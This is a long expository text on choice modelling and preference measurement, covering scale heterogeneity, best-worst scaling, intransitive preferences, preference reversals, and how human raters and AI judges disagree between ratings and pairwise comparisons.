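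In *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, Hess and Rose analysed 17,020 choices by 2,197 people in Denmark, each between two routes that differed in travel time and cost. In their simplest model, which assumes that everyone has the same preferences and scale factor, each extra minute lowered utility by 0.0365 and each extra krone by 0.0578, so people would pay about 0.63 kroner to save a minute, or 38 kroner to save an hour. When they let only the scale factor vary between people, the estimated value of an hour fell to less than 9 kroner. The scale factor cancels out of any one person's value of time, but an average across people still depends on how the model allows them to differ.

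The same division works for features of chatbot answers, even though no prices are involved. Suppose an extra 100 words lowers a rater's log-odds of approval by 0.2, and a worked example raises them by 0.6. For that rater, the example offsets 300 extra words. This figure doesn't depend on the rater's scale factor, which cancels in the ratio, or on their threshold, which stays the same from answer to answer.

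### Noisy people and people with different tastes

Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2010), in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, used ten data sets to try to estimate how much people differ in their scale factors and in their tastes at the same time. They were responding to the claim that much of the apparent variety in tastes comes from some people choosing more randomly than others. Their model draws each person's scale factor and tastes (how much they care about time or cost, for example) from probability distributions, then multiplies the tastes by the scale factor.

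Hess and Rose object that choices reveal only the product of a person's scale factor and each of their sensitivities. A person with a higher scale factor seems to care more about both time and cost, so differences in scale factor make the two apparent sensitivities correlated across people. The same correlation may arise because people who care more about time actually care more about cost too, and choices don't show which explanation is right.

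In the Danish data, adding a separate scale factor to a model with normally distributed, correlated tastes raised the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, by 307. An analyst could take this as proof that some people choose more randomly. However, multiplying a normal variable by a lognormal one produces a distribution with a new shape, and the new shape may simply fit better. Hess and Rose removed this advantage by using lognormal distributions throughout, because the product of two lognormal variables is also lognormal. Their estimates imply the following shares:

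| Model | Log-likelihood | Variance in log sensitivity to time due to the scale factor |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated tastes, no separate scale factor | −9,326.7 | None |
| Uncorrelated tastes and a scale factor | −9,326.5 | 95% |
| Correlated tastes and a scale factor | −9,323.9 | Less than 1% |

The three models fit almost equally well but lead to completely different conclusions about whether people differ in noise or in taste. Hess and Train (2017) also conclude in *Correlation and scale in mixed logit models* that a model with correlated tastes already allows for differences in scale factor.

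Hess and Rose accept that some people's choices are noisier than others'. They recommend explaining the scale factor with a measured variable, such as a characteristic of the person or the task, or adding a separate measure of how engaged people were. For raters, that measure could be their response times or their accuracy on questions with known answers.

### Best-worst scaling

On a rating scale, respondents can rate every item as important. In *best-worst scaling*, or MaxDiff, which Jordan Louviere invented, they see a few items at a time, usually four, and must pick the best and the worst. If they pick A as the best and D as the worst of A, B, C and D, we know the order of every pair except B and C. Both choices follow the logit model, with the signs of the utilities reversed for the worst item.

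The scores are only relative, because adding the same number to every utility changes neither choice. Lattery (2010), in *Anchoring Maximum Difference Scaling Against a Threshold*, imagines two respondents, Brad and Angelina, who would rank a list of features in the same order. Angelina thinks all the features are important, while Brad doesn't care about any of them. They give the same answers to every question, so they get the same scores.

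To tell Brad from Angelina, researchers also ask respondents which items pass a threshold, such as being important or worth buying. With *indirect anchoring*, respondents say after each set whether all, some or none of its items pass. With *direct anchoring*, they get a list at the end and tick the items that pass. In Lattery's survey, the list took about 19 seconds and the questions after each set took more than a minute.

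In both cases, the analyst adds the threshold to the data as an extra item with a utility of zero, like an outside option. The threshold is the worst of five items if all four items in a set pass, and the best if none pass. If only some pass, the best item beats the threshold and the worst item loses to it, but the two middle items could be on either side of it.

The first version of the indirect method ignored the answer "some". Lattery found that this version gave the right pattern of positive and negative scores for only 50 of 163 respondents. For example, 77 people had answered "all" for certain sets and "some" for the rest, and every one of them got only positive scores. When the analysis included the threshold in the "some" sets, the pattern was right for 162 respondents.

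Orme (2009), in *Anchored Scaling in MaxDiff Using Dual Response*, tested whether anchoring could put separate lists on one scale. He split 24 features of fast-food drive-throughs into the 12 that one sample considered most important and the 12 it considered least important, then showed each new respondent only one of the lists. Respondents said all four features were important in 44% of the sets from the more important list and 16% of those from the other. With indirect anchoring and only 54 people per list, every feature on the more important list scored above every feature on the other, and the first sample's scores explained 95% of the variance in the new ones.

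The two groups shared neither items nor people, so only the threshold linked them. This works if "important" means the same to both groups on average, which is plausible because Orme recruited them in the same way, though it is less plausible for any two individuals. Orme warns that people's thresholds may differ, and that anchoring gives up best-worst scaling's protection against such differences. Anchoring therefore brings back the problem of severity. People also seemed to answer more randomly about the worse list, and this noise pushed its scores closer together.

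The threshold can also depend on how researchers ask about it. Some of Lattery's respondents judged which features were "very important" both in follow-up questions and on a list. Where both formats produced a clear answer, 19–20% of the judgements passed only in the follow-up questions and 4–5% passed only on the list. Lattery suggests that people who saw ten features on one screen compared them with each other and became more selective. But Schramm and Lichters found the opposite for video games, where people seemed willing to buy more games when they answered using the list. When answers had consequences, buying nothing was the most likely of the 17 options according to the follow-up questions, but only the fifth most likely according to the list. No fixed correction could reconcile the two formats in both studies.

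The follow-up questions also showed that the threshold was unsteady. About 70% of the participants who answered them contradicted themselves at least once, saying they would buy a game after one set but wouldn't buy it after another.

### Dual response

A *dual-response* design adds the same kind of follow-up to an ordinary choice. The respondent first picks the best of several products and then says whether they would buy it.

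An ordinary choice task with a "none of these" option loses information when the products are unattractive. If product A has a utility of −1 and product B has a utility of −2, 67% of people choose neither, and their answers don't show which product they prefer. With dual response, everyone compares A and B first, so 100 people provide 100 comparisons instead of about 33.

Brazell, Diener and colleagues (2006), in *The no-choice option and dual response choice designs*, confirmed this gain in a simulation. In two studies with real respondents, they found little evidence that adding or removing "none" changed the products' relative popularity. They also found that people's use of "none" had more to do with how attractive the products were than with how hard the choice was. This supports treating "none" as a threshold, since someone who can't decide between two excellent products should still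 want to buy one. However, Parker and Schrift (2011), in *Rejectable Choice Sets*, argue that the presence of a "none" option affects how people decide, even if they don't choose it.

Hung, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Dual Response in Conjoint Analysis* that respondents considered their budget when saying whether they would buy a product, but not when picking their favourite. A model that included this budget and used both answers gave 30% more statistical information than a standard model with single answers, roughly the same as surveying 1,300 people instead of 1,000. Some of that gain may come from the better model rather than the extra question. The standard model overestimated the prices that would result from competition between firms.

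Suppose someone's favourite laptop costs $2,000, which they can't afford, but they would buy their second choice for $800. They pick the first laptop and then say they wouldn't buy it. An analyst who treats the second answer as a utility threshold would conclude that neither laptop is good enough, because even the one with the higher utility fell below the threshold. Brazell and colleagues' version of the follow-up avoids this mistake by offering all the products again alongside "none", so the buyer can switch to the cheaper laptop.

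## Intransitive raters and why ratings hide them

Giving each item a single latent utility assumes that preferences are *transitive*, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. In rock-paper-scissors, rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock, so we can't assign the three moves numbers such that the higher one always wins. Likewise, no set of utilities can describe a rater whose preferences form a cycle.

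People don't choose the same way every time, so researchers test transitivity on choice probabilities. For example, a person might choose A over B with probability P(AB) = 70% and B over C with probability P(BC) = 60%.

- *Weak stochastic transitivity* requires P(AC) to be at least 50%.
- *Strong stochastic transitivity* requires P(AC) to be at least 70%, the larger of the other two.

If P(AC) is 78%, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, both conditions hold. If it is 55%, only the weak one holds. If it is 40%, neither holds, and the person's majority choices form a cycle. The Bradley–Terry model always satisfies the strong condition, because the gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C. Choices that satisfy only the weak condition still give a ranking, but the model misestimates the distances between items.

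### Tversky's gambles

In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) set out to produce preference cycles using five gambles. Gamble a offered 7 chances in 24 of winning $5.00. Each later gamble added one chance in 24 and took 25 cents off the prize, so gamble e offered 11 chances in 24 of winning $4.00. The cards showed the prize as a number but the odds only as a slice of a disc, which made small differences in the odds hard to see. Tversky expected some people to choose the bigger prize when comparing adjacent gambles, but the better odds when the gambles were far apart in the series.

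Tversky tried this on 18 Harvard students and kept the eight whose first choices leaned toward intransitivity. Over five weeks, each of the eight made every choice 20 times. One preferred each gamble to the next 75–85% of the time, but chose a over e only 15% of the time. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, five of them significantly by Tversky's test. Another student explained that he took the higher prize when the difference between the gambles was small and the better odds when it was big. The students were almost certain that their preferences were transitive.

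Tversky's rule can be sensible. An employer might care most about intelligence but treat a difference of 3 IQ points or less as measurement error and, when the difference is that small, prefer the more experienced applicant. Ann has an IQ of 120 and six years of experience, Bea 123 and four years, and Cal 126 and two years. The employer prefers Ann to Bea and Bea to Cal because of their experience. But she prefers Cal to Ann, because the two small differences she ignored add up to 6 points.

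### Transitive orders that add up to a cycle

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, object that a person's majority choices can cycle even if the person never has a cyclic preference. In their example, a professor lets her student suggest two meeting places and picks the one nearer to where she has just taught. She teaches in three buildings, so her order of preference among places A, B and C is ABC, BCA or CAB, each a third of the time.

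| Order that day | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | Yes | Yes | No |
| BCA | No | Yes | Yes |
| CAB | Yes | No | Yes |
| Share of days | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The majority choices form a cycle, although the professor's order on each day is transitive. The Marquis de Condorcet pointed out in 1785 that the same thing happens when three people with these orders vote.

No order can say "yes" to all three questions, so however we mix transitive orders,

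P(AB) + P(BC) + P(CA) ≤ 2.

This is the *triangle inequality*. The professor, who is transitive every day, satisfies it because her shares add up to exactly 2, even though she violates weak stochastic transitivity. A colleague of hers chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. His choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, but his shares add up to 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1, so no mixture of transitive orders can explain them.

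Regenwetter and colleagues applied the inequality to Tversky's data. The student who chose a over e 15% of the time, and so e over a 85% of the time, also chose a over c 70% of the time and c over e 60% of the time. The sum 0.70 + 0.60 + 0.85 is 2.15, which exceeds the limit of 2. With only 20 choices per pair, chance could easily produce this excess (p = 0.34). Six of the eight students exceeded the limit somewhere, but only one did so significantly. An earlier reanalysis, which applied the correct statistics to Tversky's own criterion, had also found only one significant violation. Regenwetter and colleagues then tested 18 unscreened students on three sets of gambles and again found only one significant violator, which they attributed to the false positives that any such test produces.

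I think they are right that Tversky's evidence is much weaker than its reputation, but passing their test doesn't prove that someone is transitive, because the student who described the intransitive rule in his own words also passed it (p = 0.25). The one violator in the new study failed on both sets of cash gambles (p < 0.01 each time), which is hard to attribute to chance. Cycles within one person therefore probably exist but are rare among people who weren't selected for having them. Birnbaum (2010) found few people whose choices fitted any rule of Tversky's type. The dispute continues, and *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and Luckman, 2024) compares explanations for such cycles.

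### Cycles, mixtures and noise

Someone whose preferences really are cyclic can produce the same shares as the professor. Suppose this person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but makes a mistake in a third of their choices. All three shares are again 2/3. We can tell the two apart by asking about all three pairs in one round, while each person's circumstances stay the same.

| | Share for each of A over B, B over C, C over A | Rounds with a cycle |
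|---|---|---|
| Three transitive orders, each a third of the time | 67% | 0% |
| One real cycle, with mistakes | 67% | 33% |
| Coin flips | 50% | 25% |

A person who flips coins cycles in a quarter of the rounds, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles, so a simple count of cycles is a poor measure of intransitivity. But the coin flipper's cycles go in either direction equally often, and with enough repetition the shares settle at 50%. The real cycle goes in its usual direction in 30% of rounds and in the opposite direction in only 4%. If the three orders belong to different people, analysing each person separately makes the cycle disappear, even without complete rounds.

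When asked for complete rounds, people who remember their first two answers may adjust the third to fit. Tversky mixed in other gambles to make his students' earlier choices harder to remember.

### Where a cycle goes in ratings

Ratings can't contain a cycle, because numbers are transitive. If A has a higher score than B, and B a higher score than C, then A has a higher score than C. Tversky made the same point about any model that gives each option its own value. If the employer rates Ann, Bea and Cal from 1 to 10, her ratings will fail to match at least one of her three choices.

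Collecting ratings instead of comparisons may lose nothing. Tversky thought that people tend to judge each option as a whole when they see options one at a time, and to compare them feature by feature when they see them side by side. An employer who rates applicants separately might never apply the rule that ignores small IQ differences, so there would be no cycle for the ratings to hide. People also sometimes rate A above B and then choose B, without any cycle. But if people's preferences do cycle, the cycle must affect the ratings in some other way.

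Average ratings can hide a cycle in a group's majority preferences. Suppose three raters rank the items ABC, BCA and CAB, and each gives a 3 to their favourite, a 2 to the next and a 1 to the last. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Yet every item gets one 3, one 2 and one 1, for an average of 2. Three raters who had no preference among the items and gave each a 2 would produce the same averages.

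An analyst who looks only at the average ratings will treat the spread around them as noise. The ratings of any two of the three raters have a correlation of −0.5, so all three raters look unreliable, even if each would repeat their own ratings tomorrow.

We can still recover this cycle by counting how many raters scored A above B, B above C and C above A. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) does something similar with AI benchmarks. A single measure such as accuracy or running time can't produce a cycle because it is a score, but majority votes among three such measures often do. The count requires the same raters to score all three items, so we can't recover the cycle if each user rates only the answer to their own prompt.

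A cycle in one person's preferences can instead make their ratings depend on what else they saw. Suppose the employer rates each applicant just after meeting another one, giving a 7 if she prefers the new applicant to the previous one and a 4 if she doesn't. Ann gets a 7 after Bea and a 4 after Cal. Ann's average is 6.25 if she follows Bea three-quarters of the time, and 4.75 if she follows Cal three-quarters of the time. If each applicant follows the other two equally often, all three average 5.5.

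Repeating the ratings in different contexts can reveal the cycle, but a change in Ann's rating is not enough. A strong applicant may simply make whoever comes next look worse. If that effect depends only on who came before, the following sum is zero, because each applicant's value and effect on others appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

(Ann after Bea − Bea after Ann) + (Bea after Cal − Cal after Bea) + (Cal after Ann − Ann after Cal).

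Here each bracket is 7 − 4 = 3, so the sum is 9, and an ordinary contrast effect can't explain the ratings.

Ratings can also produce cycles if the analyst keeps several scores for each item instead of one. Suppose a judge scores answer A as 2, 4 or 9, answer B as 1, 6 or 8, and answer C as 3, 5 or 7, with equal probability. All three average 5. But if we draw one score for each answer, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in five cases out of nine. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that some rules for comparing distributions of scores from AI judges can produce such cycles, but that the cycling is negligible compared with what happens when the judges are asked to choose between pairs.

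### Models that keep the cycle

With comparison data, we can store a number for each pair of items instead of a score for each item. The number is positive if the first item tends to win and changes sign when we swap the two, so a table of these numbers is *skew-symmetric*. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) writes the orders ABC, BCA and CAB as three tables with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The average of these tables has 1/3 for A over B, B over C and C over A, so it preserves the cycle that average ratings lose.

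In *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, Singh and Davidov (2026) split preferences into a part that scores can explain and a cyclic part. For example, let A, B and C have scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, and let the cyclic part add 0.5 to the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A. Then A beats B 73% of the time, B beats C 73% of the time and A beats C 62% of the time. These preferences violate strong stochastic transitivity but don't form a cycle. If the cyclic part is 1.5 instead, the first two figures rise to 88% and C beats A 62% of the time, which forms a cycle. Singh and Davidov explain that preferences become intransitive when the cyclic part dominates.

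With 20 items, the extra flexibility means estimating 171 more numbers, because there are 190 pairs but only 19 independent gaps between scores. There may also be no best item. One alternative is to look for a game-theoretic equilibrium, which in rock-paper-scissors is to play each option a third of the time.

### Cycles among AI judges

An AI judge's choices can form a cycle because of the order in which it sees the answers. Suppose a judge always picks the first answer. If we show it A then B, B then C, and C then A, it will pick A, B and C, which looks like a cycle even though the judge has no preference among the answers. Showing each pair in both orders reveals the problem.

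Recent judges still show position bias. In *mimeo* (2026), gpt-5.6-terra-pro gave the same verdict in 54–79% of pairs when the order of the two responses was swapped, depending on the test, and deepseek-v4-pro did so in 32–71%. These judges could also call a tie, and a change between a win and a tie counted as a different verdict.

*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) tested 20 models and found fewer cycles in the more capable ones, but order effects may explain part of this trend. Without the models that strongly favoured one position, the correlation between capability and cycles was −0.60 in one dataset and −0.25 (not significant) in the other. The paper gives more weight to the results for all 20 models, on the grounds that a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. The cause still matters in practice, because averaging over both orders can reduce an order effect but can't remove a true cycle.

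Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, separated intransitivity from the effect of answer order, using judges that are now old. They averaged each verdict over both orders and still found cycles for 4–8% of instructions with GPT-4-Turbo and 21–23% with GPT-3.5-Turbo, the latter close to the 25% expected from coin flips. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the order changed at least one verdict on more than 96% of instructions. But GPT-4-Turbo cycled on some instructions where the order changed none of the three verdicts. Xu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4-Turbo applied different criteria to different pairs when the answers were of similar quality. *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking* (2025) similarly links cycles to queries for which a document can be relevant in several valid ways.

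The cycles between models disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged over all the instructions. But when they ranked 20 models by win rate against a common opponent, only 20% of the models kept the same rank regardless of the opponent.

Later measurements of how often raters' preferences form cycles vary widely. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5 on long answers to questions. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), the judge JEV compared every pair among 80 responses and produced 639 cycles in 82,160 triples, where coin flips would have produced about 20,500. It satisfied weak stochastic transitivity in 98% of the triples tested but strong stochastic transitivity in 80%. One score per response would therefore capture JEV's ranking well, but not how strongly it prefers one response to another. Swapping the order of the two responses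 changed JEV's verdict in 37% of the pairs where it gave its choice a probability below 50%, and in none where the probability was above 95%.

A low overall rate of cycles can hide documents with many of them. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) had judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. Only 0.8–4.1% of triples were cycles, but 33–50% of documents had at least one. On the worst document, 17 of the 56 triples were cycles. The paper says this is not random noise, but coin flips would produce 14 on average, so the judge may have been unable to tell those summaries apart.

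In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested whether one ordering plus noise could explain such inconsistencies. They asked seven models to compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. Strong stochastic transitivity failed significantly even when they kept the wording and order of presentation fixed. A mixture of several transitive orderings, like the professor's, often predicted new comparisons better than a single ordering. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third in population among 50 cities in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one.

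Chawla and colleagues' mixture doesn't prove that the models switch between orderings. They acknowledge that noise correlated across comparisons could look the same, and in 9 of the 28 model-task combinations, the method found essentially one ordering.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, found less support for mixtures. They asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, for every pair of seven moral principles. Each model answered 12 sets of these questions, at six levels of severity and in both orders of presentation. Weak stochastic transitivity held in 36 of the 60 sets, but a mixture of transitive orders could explain only 13. The researchers read the probabilities directly from the models, so sampling error could not account for small violations, whereas it could for Tversky's students. Reversing the order of presentation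 changed the ranking, or the cycles, in 26 of 30 cases.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models had transitive rankings, and the four rankings were nearly identical. For three of the four, the average ranking matched none of the model's 12 individual sets, so averaging can create a new order, just as it can create a cycle from raters who are all transitive.

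## When the same person's ratings and comparisons disagree

Someone whose preferences are transitive can still rate A above B and then choose B over A. The threshold model assumes that the same latent utilities underlie both ratings and choices, so it can explain such contradictions only as noise. Noise should produce them in both directions, and mostly between items of similar quality. But psychologists have found contradictions that nearly always go in the same direction.

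### Preference reversals

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed 173 students pairs of gambles. Each pair had a safe gamble with a small prize and a long shot with a large one, and their average payoffs were almost equal. In one pair, the safe gamble gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students first chose one gamble from each pair. Later they saw the gambles one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each.

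Most of the students (127, or 73%) put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe gamble. The opposite reversal was much rarer. The usual explanation is that people naming a price in dollars start from the prize, which is also in dollars, and don't adjust enough for the odds. When they choose, they focus more on the chance of winning. This resembles the time trade-off, where people give extra weight to years because they answer in years.

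The students' pricing task asked for a different kind of answer than their other task, and it showed only one gamble at a time. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) kept the kind of answer the same by asking everyone how much they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered $27 for the larger dictionary and $19 for the smaller one. People who saw only one offered $20 for the larger or $24 for the smaller.

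Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is bad. The number of entries therefore has little effect on the price people offer until they can compare the dictionary with another one. Hsee calls judging the two together *joint evaluation* and judging one alone *separate evaluation*. In another experiment, he found a similar reversal for CD players, where the amount of distortion in the sound was hard to judge. The reversal disappeared when he told people the range of distortion that CD players usually have, which is good evidence for his explanation.

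The same could happen with chatbot answers, because a reader may not notice that an answer leaves out an important fact until they see another answer that includes it. Suppose people give accuracy a weight of 0.2 when they see one answer and 1 when they see two, but always give polish a weight of 1.

| | Accuracy | Polish | Utility alone | Utility side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 2 | 1 | 1.4 | 3 |
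| Answer B | 1 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.5 |

The annotator rates answer B higher but prefers A in a direct comparison because B is missing a fact that A includes. Collecting more ratings doesn't resolve this disagreement, and neither does correcting for the annotator's severity, which shifts both ratings by the same amount. Which format is better depends on what we want to know. Most users see one answer at a time, so separate ratings may predict their satisfaction better. Comparisons may better identify the answer that meets their needs, since users can need a fact without noticing that it's missing.

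### Ratings and comparisons of chatbot answers

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, looked for such conflicts in judgements of answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot. Crowd workers rated 1,000 answers from 1 to 7, one at a time. Workers also compared the same answers in 500 pairs, with ties allowed. Four workers judged each item, and the main analysis combined the judgements of three. Thirteen workers gave the ratings and thirteen, apparently different people, made the comparisons, so the study compares the judgements of two groups rather than each person's ratings with their own comparisons.

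The two formats gave different verdicts for 59.4% of pairs:

| | Comparison: tie | Comparison: answer 1 | Comparison: answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ratings | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Answer 1 rated higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Answer 2 rated higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

In most of these conflicts, the two answers tied in one format but not the other, which happened in 45% of all pairs. The formats favoured opposite answers in only 14.2% of pairs. Some of the ties may come from rounding. Bansal and colleagues rounded average ratings to whole numbers when they measured agreement between workers. If they did the same here, averages of 5.67 and 6.33 would both count as 6.

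The result is still not reassuring after accounting for ties. The two formats agreed on 40.6% of pairs, while two unrelated sets of verdicts with the same totals would agree on 33%. When both formats produced a winner, the winners differed in about a third of cases, compared with half for coin flips.

Much of this may be ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues also compared one worker's choices with the majority of three others, counting half a point when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. If we score the table the same way, ratings and comparisons agree 63.1% of the time, so changing the format lowered agreement about as much as changing the worker did. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because a verdict from three workers should be steadier than one worker's, so the format could still have had some effect. Conflicts were also more common when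 the two answers had similar ratings, as we would expect from noise.

In a further test, people rated both answers in a pair from 1 to 7 while looking at them side by side. Like Hsee's experiment, this kept the kind of judgment the same. These ratings ordered the answers differently from the separate ratings in 58% of 500 pairs. Bansal and colleagues don't report how many of these differences involved ties or whether the same people gave both sets of ratings, so ties and differences between people could account for most of the 58%.

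The workers' explanations don't show a consistent direction either. In a case described in the paper's abstract, people rated a denser answer higher but preferred accuracy when comparing. In an example in the main text, those who compared the answers preferred the denser one, while those who rated them marked it down. Lichtenstein and Slovic could predict which way their students would reverse, but nobody has shown that the direction can be predicted for the chatbot answers.

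GPT-3.5-Turbo judged about 42,000 pairs, and its ratings and comparisons gave different verdicts for 58% of them and opposite verdicts for 9%. The instructions for comparisons didn't offer a tie. Bansal and colleagues recorded a tie when swapping the order of the answers changed the model's verdict, which happened in 47% of pairs. Many of these ties probably reflect a bias towards one position rather than a judgement that the answers were equally good.

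Whether people rated or compared answers also affected which training method looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared the chosen answers with those from an older OpenAI model, the win rate was 33.9% without a reward model, 39.2% with the one trained on ratings, and 45.1% with the one trained on comparisons. When people rated the answers separately, the reward model trained on ratings raised the win rate by 5.0 points and the one trained on comparisons raised it by 4.3. That 0.7-point difference is too small to be meaningful with 553 test questions, so training on comparisons had an advantage only when people made comparisons. The reward model trained on comparisons also had more data, with 46,500 comparisons against 24,600 ratings.

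### Conflicts in newer AI judges

*TrustJudge* (2025) calls this problem *score-comparison inconsistency* in AI judges. More recent models still have it. In *TrustRoboReward*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini score robot videos, and answers to questions about them, from 1 to 5 and also compare the same items in pairs. The scores and comparisons disagreed about which item was better for 20% of pairs. This figure leaves out ties, so the comparable figures are the 9% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and the 14% for the crowd workers, although judging robot videos is a different task.

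One remedy is to replace a judge's written score with the average of all possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each. This breaks many ties, but it left opposite verdicts in 20.46% of the robot pairs, slightly more than the original 20.15%. A judge confident in a 2 for one video and a 4 for another will still have averages near 2 and 4, even if it picks the first video in a comparison.

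Wang and colleagues instead change the scores to fit the comparisons. Suppose four videos have scores of 1, 3, 2 and 5, and the comparisons rank them in that order from worst to best. The two middle scores are out of order, so the method replaces both with their average of 2.5, which it rounds up to 3. This removes every reversal from the training data by assuming that the comparisons are right.

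As evidence for that assumption, the paper reports that four AI models' comparisons matched human experts' rankings better than the models' scores did. But ranking is a form of comparison, so whatever gives comparisons their different weights may also affect the rankings. Evidence that is neither a score nor a comparison, such as whether the robot finished its task, would be more convincing.

An AI judge's comparisons can also disagree with each other. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) proposes measuring how often a judge changes which answer it prefers when the two answers swap places. Both position bias and randomness can cause these changes, but we can separate them by also repeating some comparisons in the same order. A judge that always picks the first answer will make the same choice every time, while one that picks at random will change its choice half the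 time.

### Rating the same thing twice

To know how much of the conflict between formats is noise, we need to know how often people contradict themselves within one format. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of repeated scores in PRISM, and the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 19.9% of them. This figure is hard to interpret because of how the researchers selected the pairs.

They used a language model to measure how similar two texts are, and kept pairs with a similarity of at least 0.9 out of 1. Of the 136 pairs with conflicting scores, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical answers. In the other 71, the person had scored two different answers and may have liked one more. We also can't calculate how often people gave identical answers conflicting scores without knowing how many identical answers received similar scores.

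A robustness check used the same similarity threshold but had 43,933 pairs instead of 683, and 54.9% of them had conflicting scores. The paper doesn't explain the difference. PRISM's participants scored several models' answers to the same opening prompt, so most pairs in the larger set are probably different answers to the same prompt.

In 44 of the 136 pairs, the prompt, the answer and the chatbot were all the same. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the rater had no real preference to report in 25 of these, including the exchange of greetings. In another 14, the rater could reasonably have judged the answer by different standards on different occasions. For example, one person gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could seem either balanced or evasive. As with the dictionaries, the person may have been thinking about a different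 quality each time. Several of the published examples include a score of exactly 50, which might also mean that the person didn't move the slider.

PluriHarms contains no repeated prompts, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for prompts with similar meanings. They found only seven pairs, which about 100 people had rated for harm. The same person's two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 35.7% of cases. But in four of the seven pairs, the researchers thought one prompt was more harmful, for instance because it asked for more graphic detail about cruelty to a cat. Someone who rated that prompt 20 points higher would count towards the 35.7% despite agreeing with the researchers about which prompt was more harmful.

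The three remaining pairs are a better test, because the researchers considered the two prompts equivalent:

| Subject of both prompts | Average harm ratings | Raters whose two ratings differed by more than 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 6 and 6 | 11% |
| How to reverse-engineer an app | 48 and 49 | 37% |
| How to override a reactor's safety systems | 80 and 65 | 42% |

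People look most consistent about Goldman Sachs, but their ratings are so close to the bottom of the scale that they could hardly disagree with themselves by much. Someone who only gives ratings between 0 and 10 can't contradict themselves by 15 points. The same applies at the top of the scale, so a rater who considers most prompts extremely harmful can look consistent just because their ratings are close together.

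This matters for the finding that the more consistent half of the raters also gave harsher ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues measured consistency within themes, such as self-harm or privacy, rather than from repeated ratings. They sorted the prompts by theme, measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, and divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. They counted a low ratio as consistent.

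Dividing by the person's own variation helps correct for people who use only a small part of the scale, but it doesn't remove the problem at the ends of the scale. Suppose two people rate five dangerous prompts and five harmless ones, and both give the harmless prompts 0. The strict rater gives every dangerous prompt 100, so her ratings don't vary within that theme and her ratio is 0. The lenient rater gives the dangerous prompts 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, so his ratio for that theme is 0.69. He looks less consistent, although he may have ordered the prompts perfectly and may give the same ratings if asked again.

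Across PluriHarms, the ratio correlated at −0.65 with a person's average harm rating. We can't tell how much of this comes from careless raters being lenient and how much from strict raters reaching the top of the scale. Dropping people with high ratios may therefore remove those who distinguish most carefully between degrees of harm.

The effect on majority verdicts may also be smaller than the 18.6% the paper reports. Its appendix describes repeatedly drawing five raters and taking a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50. Using only the more consistent half of raters changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so the 18.6% seems to count both sets of changes, 28 in total. Dropping the less consistent raters would then change about 11% of verdicts, and some of those might also change if we dropped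 half the raters at random.

Repeating items is a direct and fairly cheap test of a rater's consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest giving people 5–8% of their items again, after at least 20 others. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is enough to catch someone who answers at random but not to rank careful raters. If someone agrees with themselves 80% of the time, an estimate of that rate from 20 repeats has a standard error of 9 percentage points.

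### How much each judgement tells us

If ratings and comparisons measure the same utilities, we can ask which gives more information for the effort. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah and colleagues (2014) found that comparisons were usually less noisy per judgement than scores, and took less time, in a range of tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk. But a comparison records less, since it shows which item is better and not by how much. They concluded that comparisons give better estimates only when their noise is low enough to make up for this.

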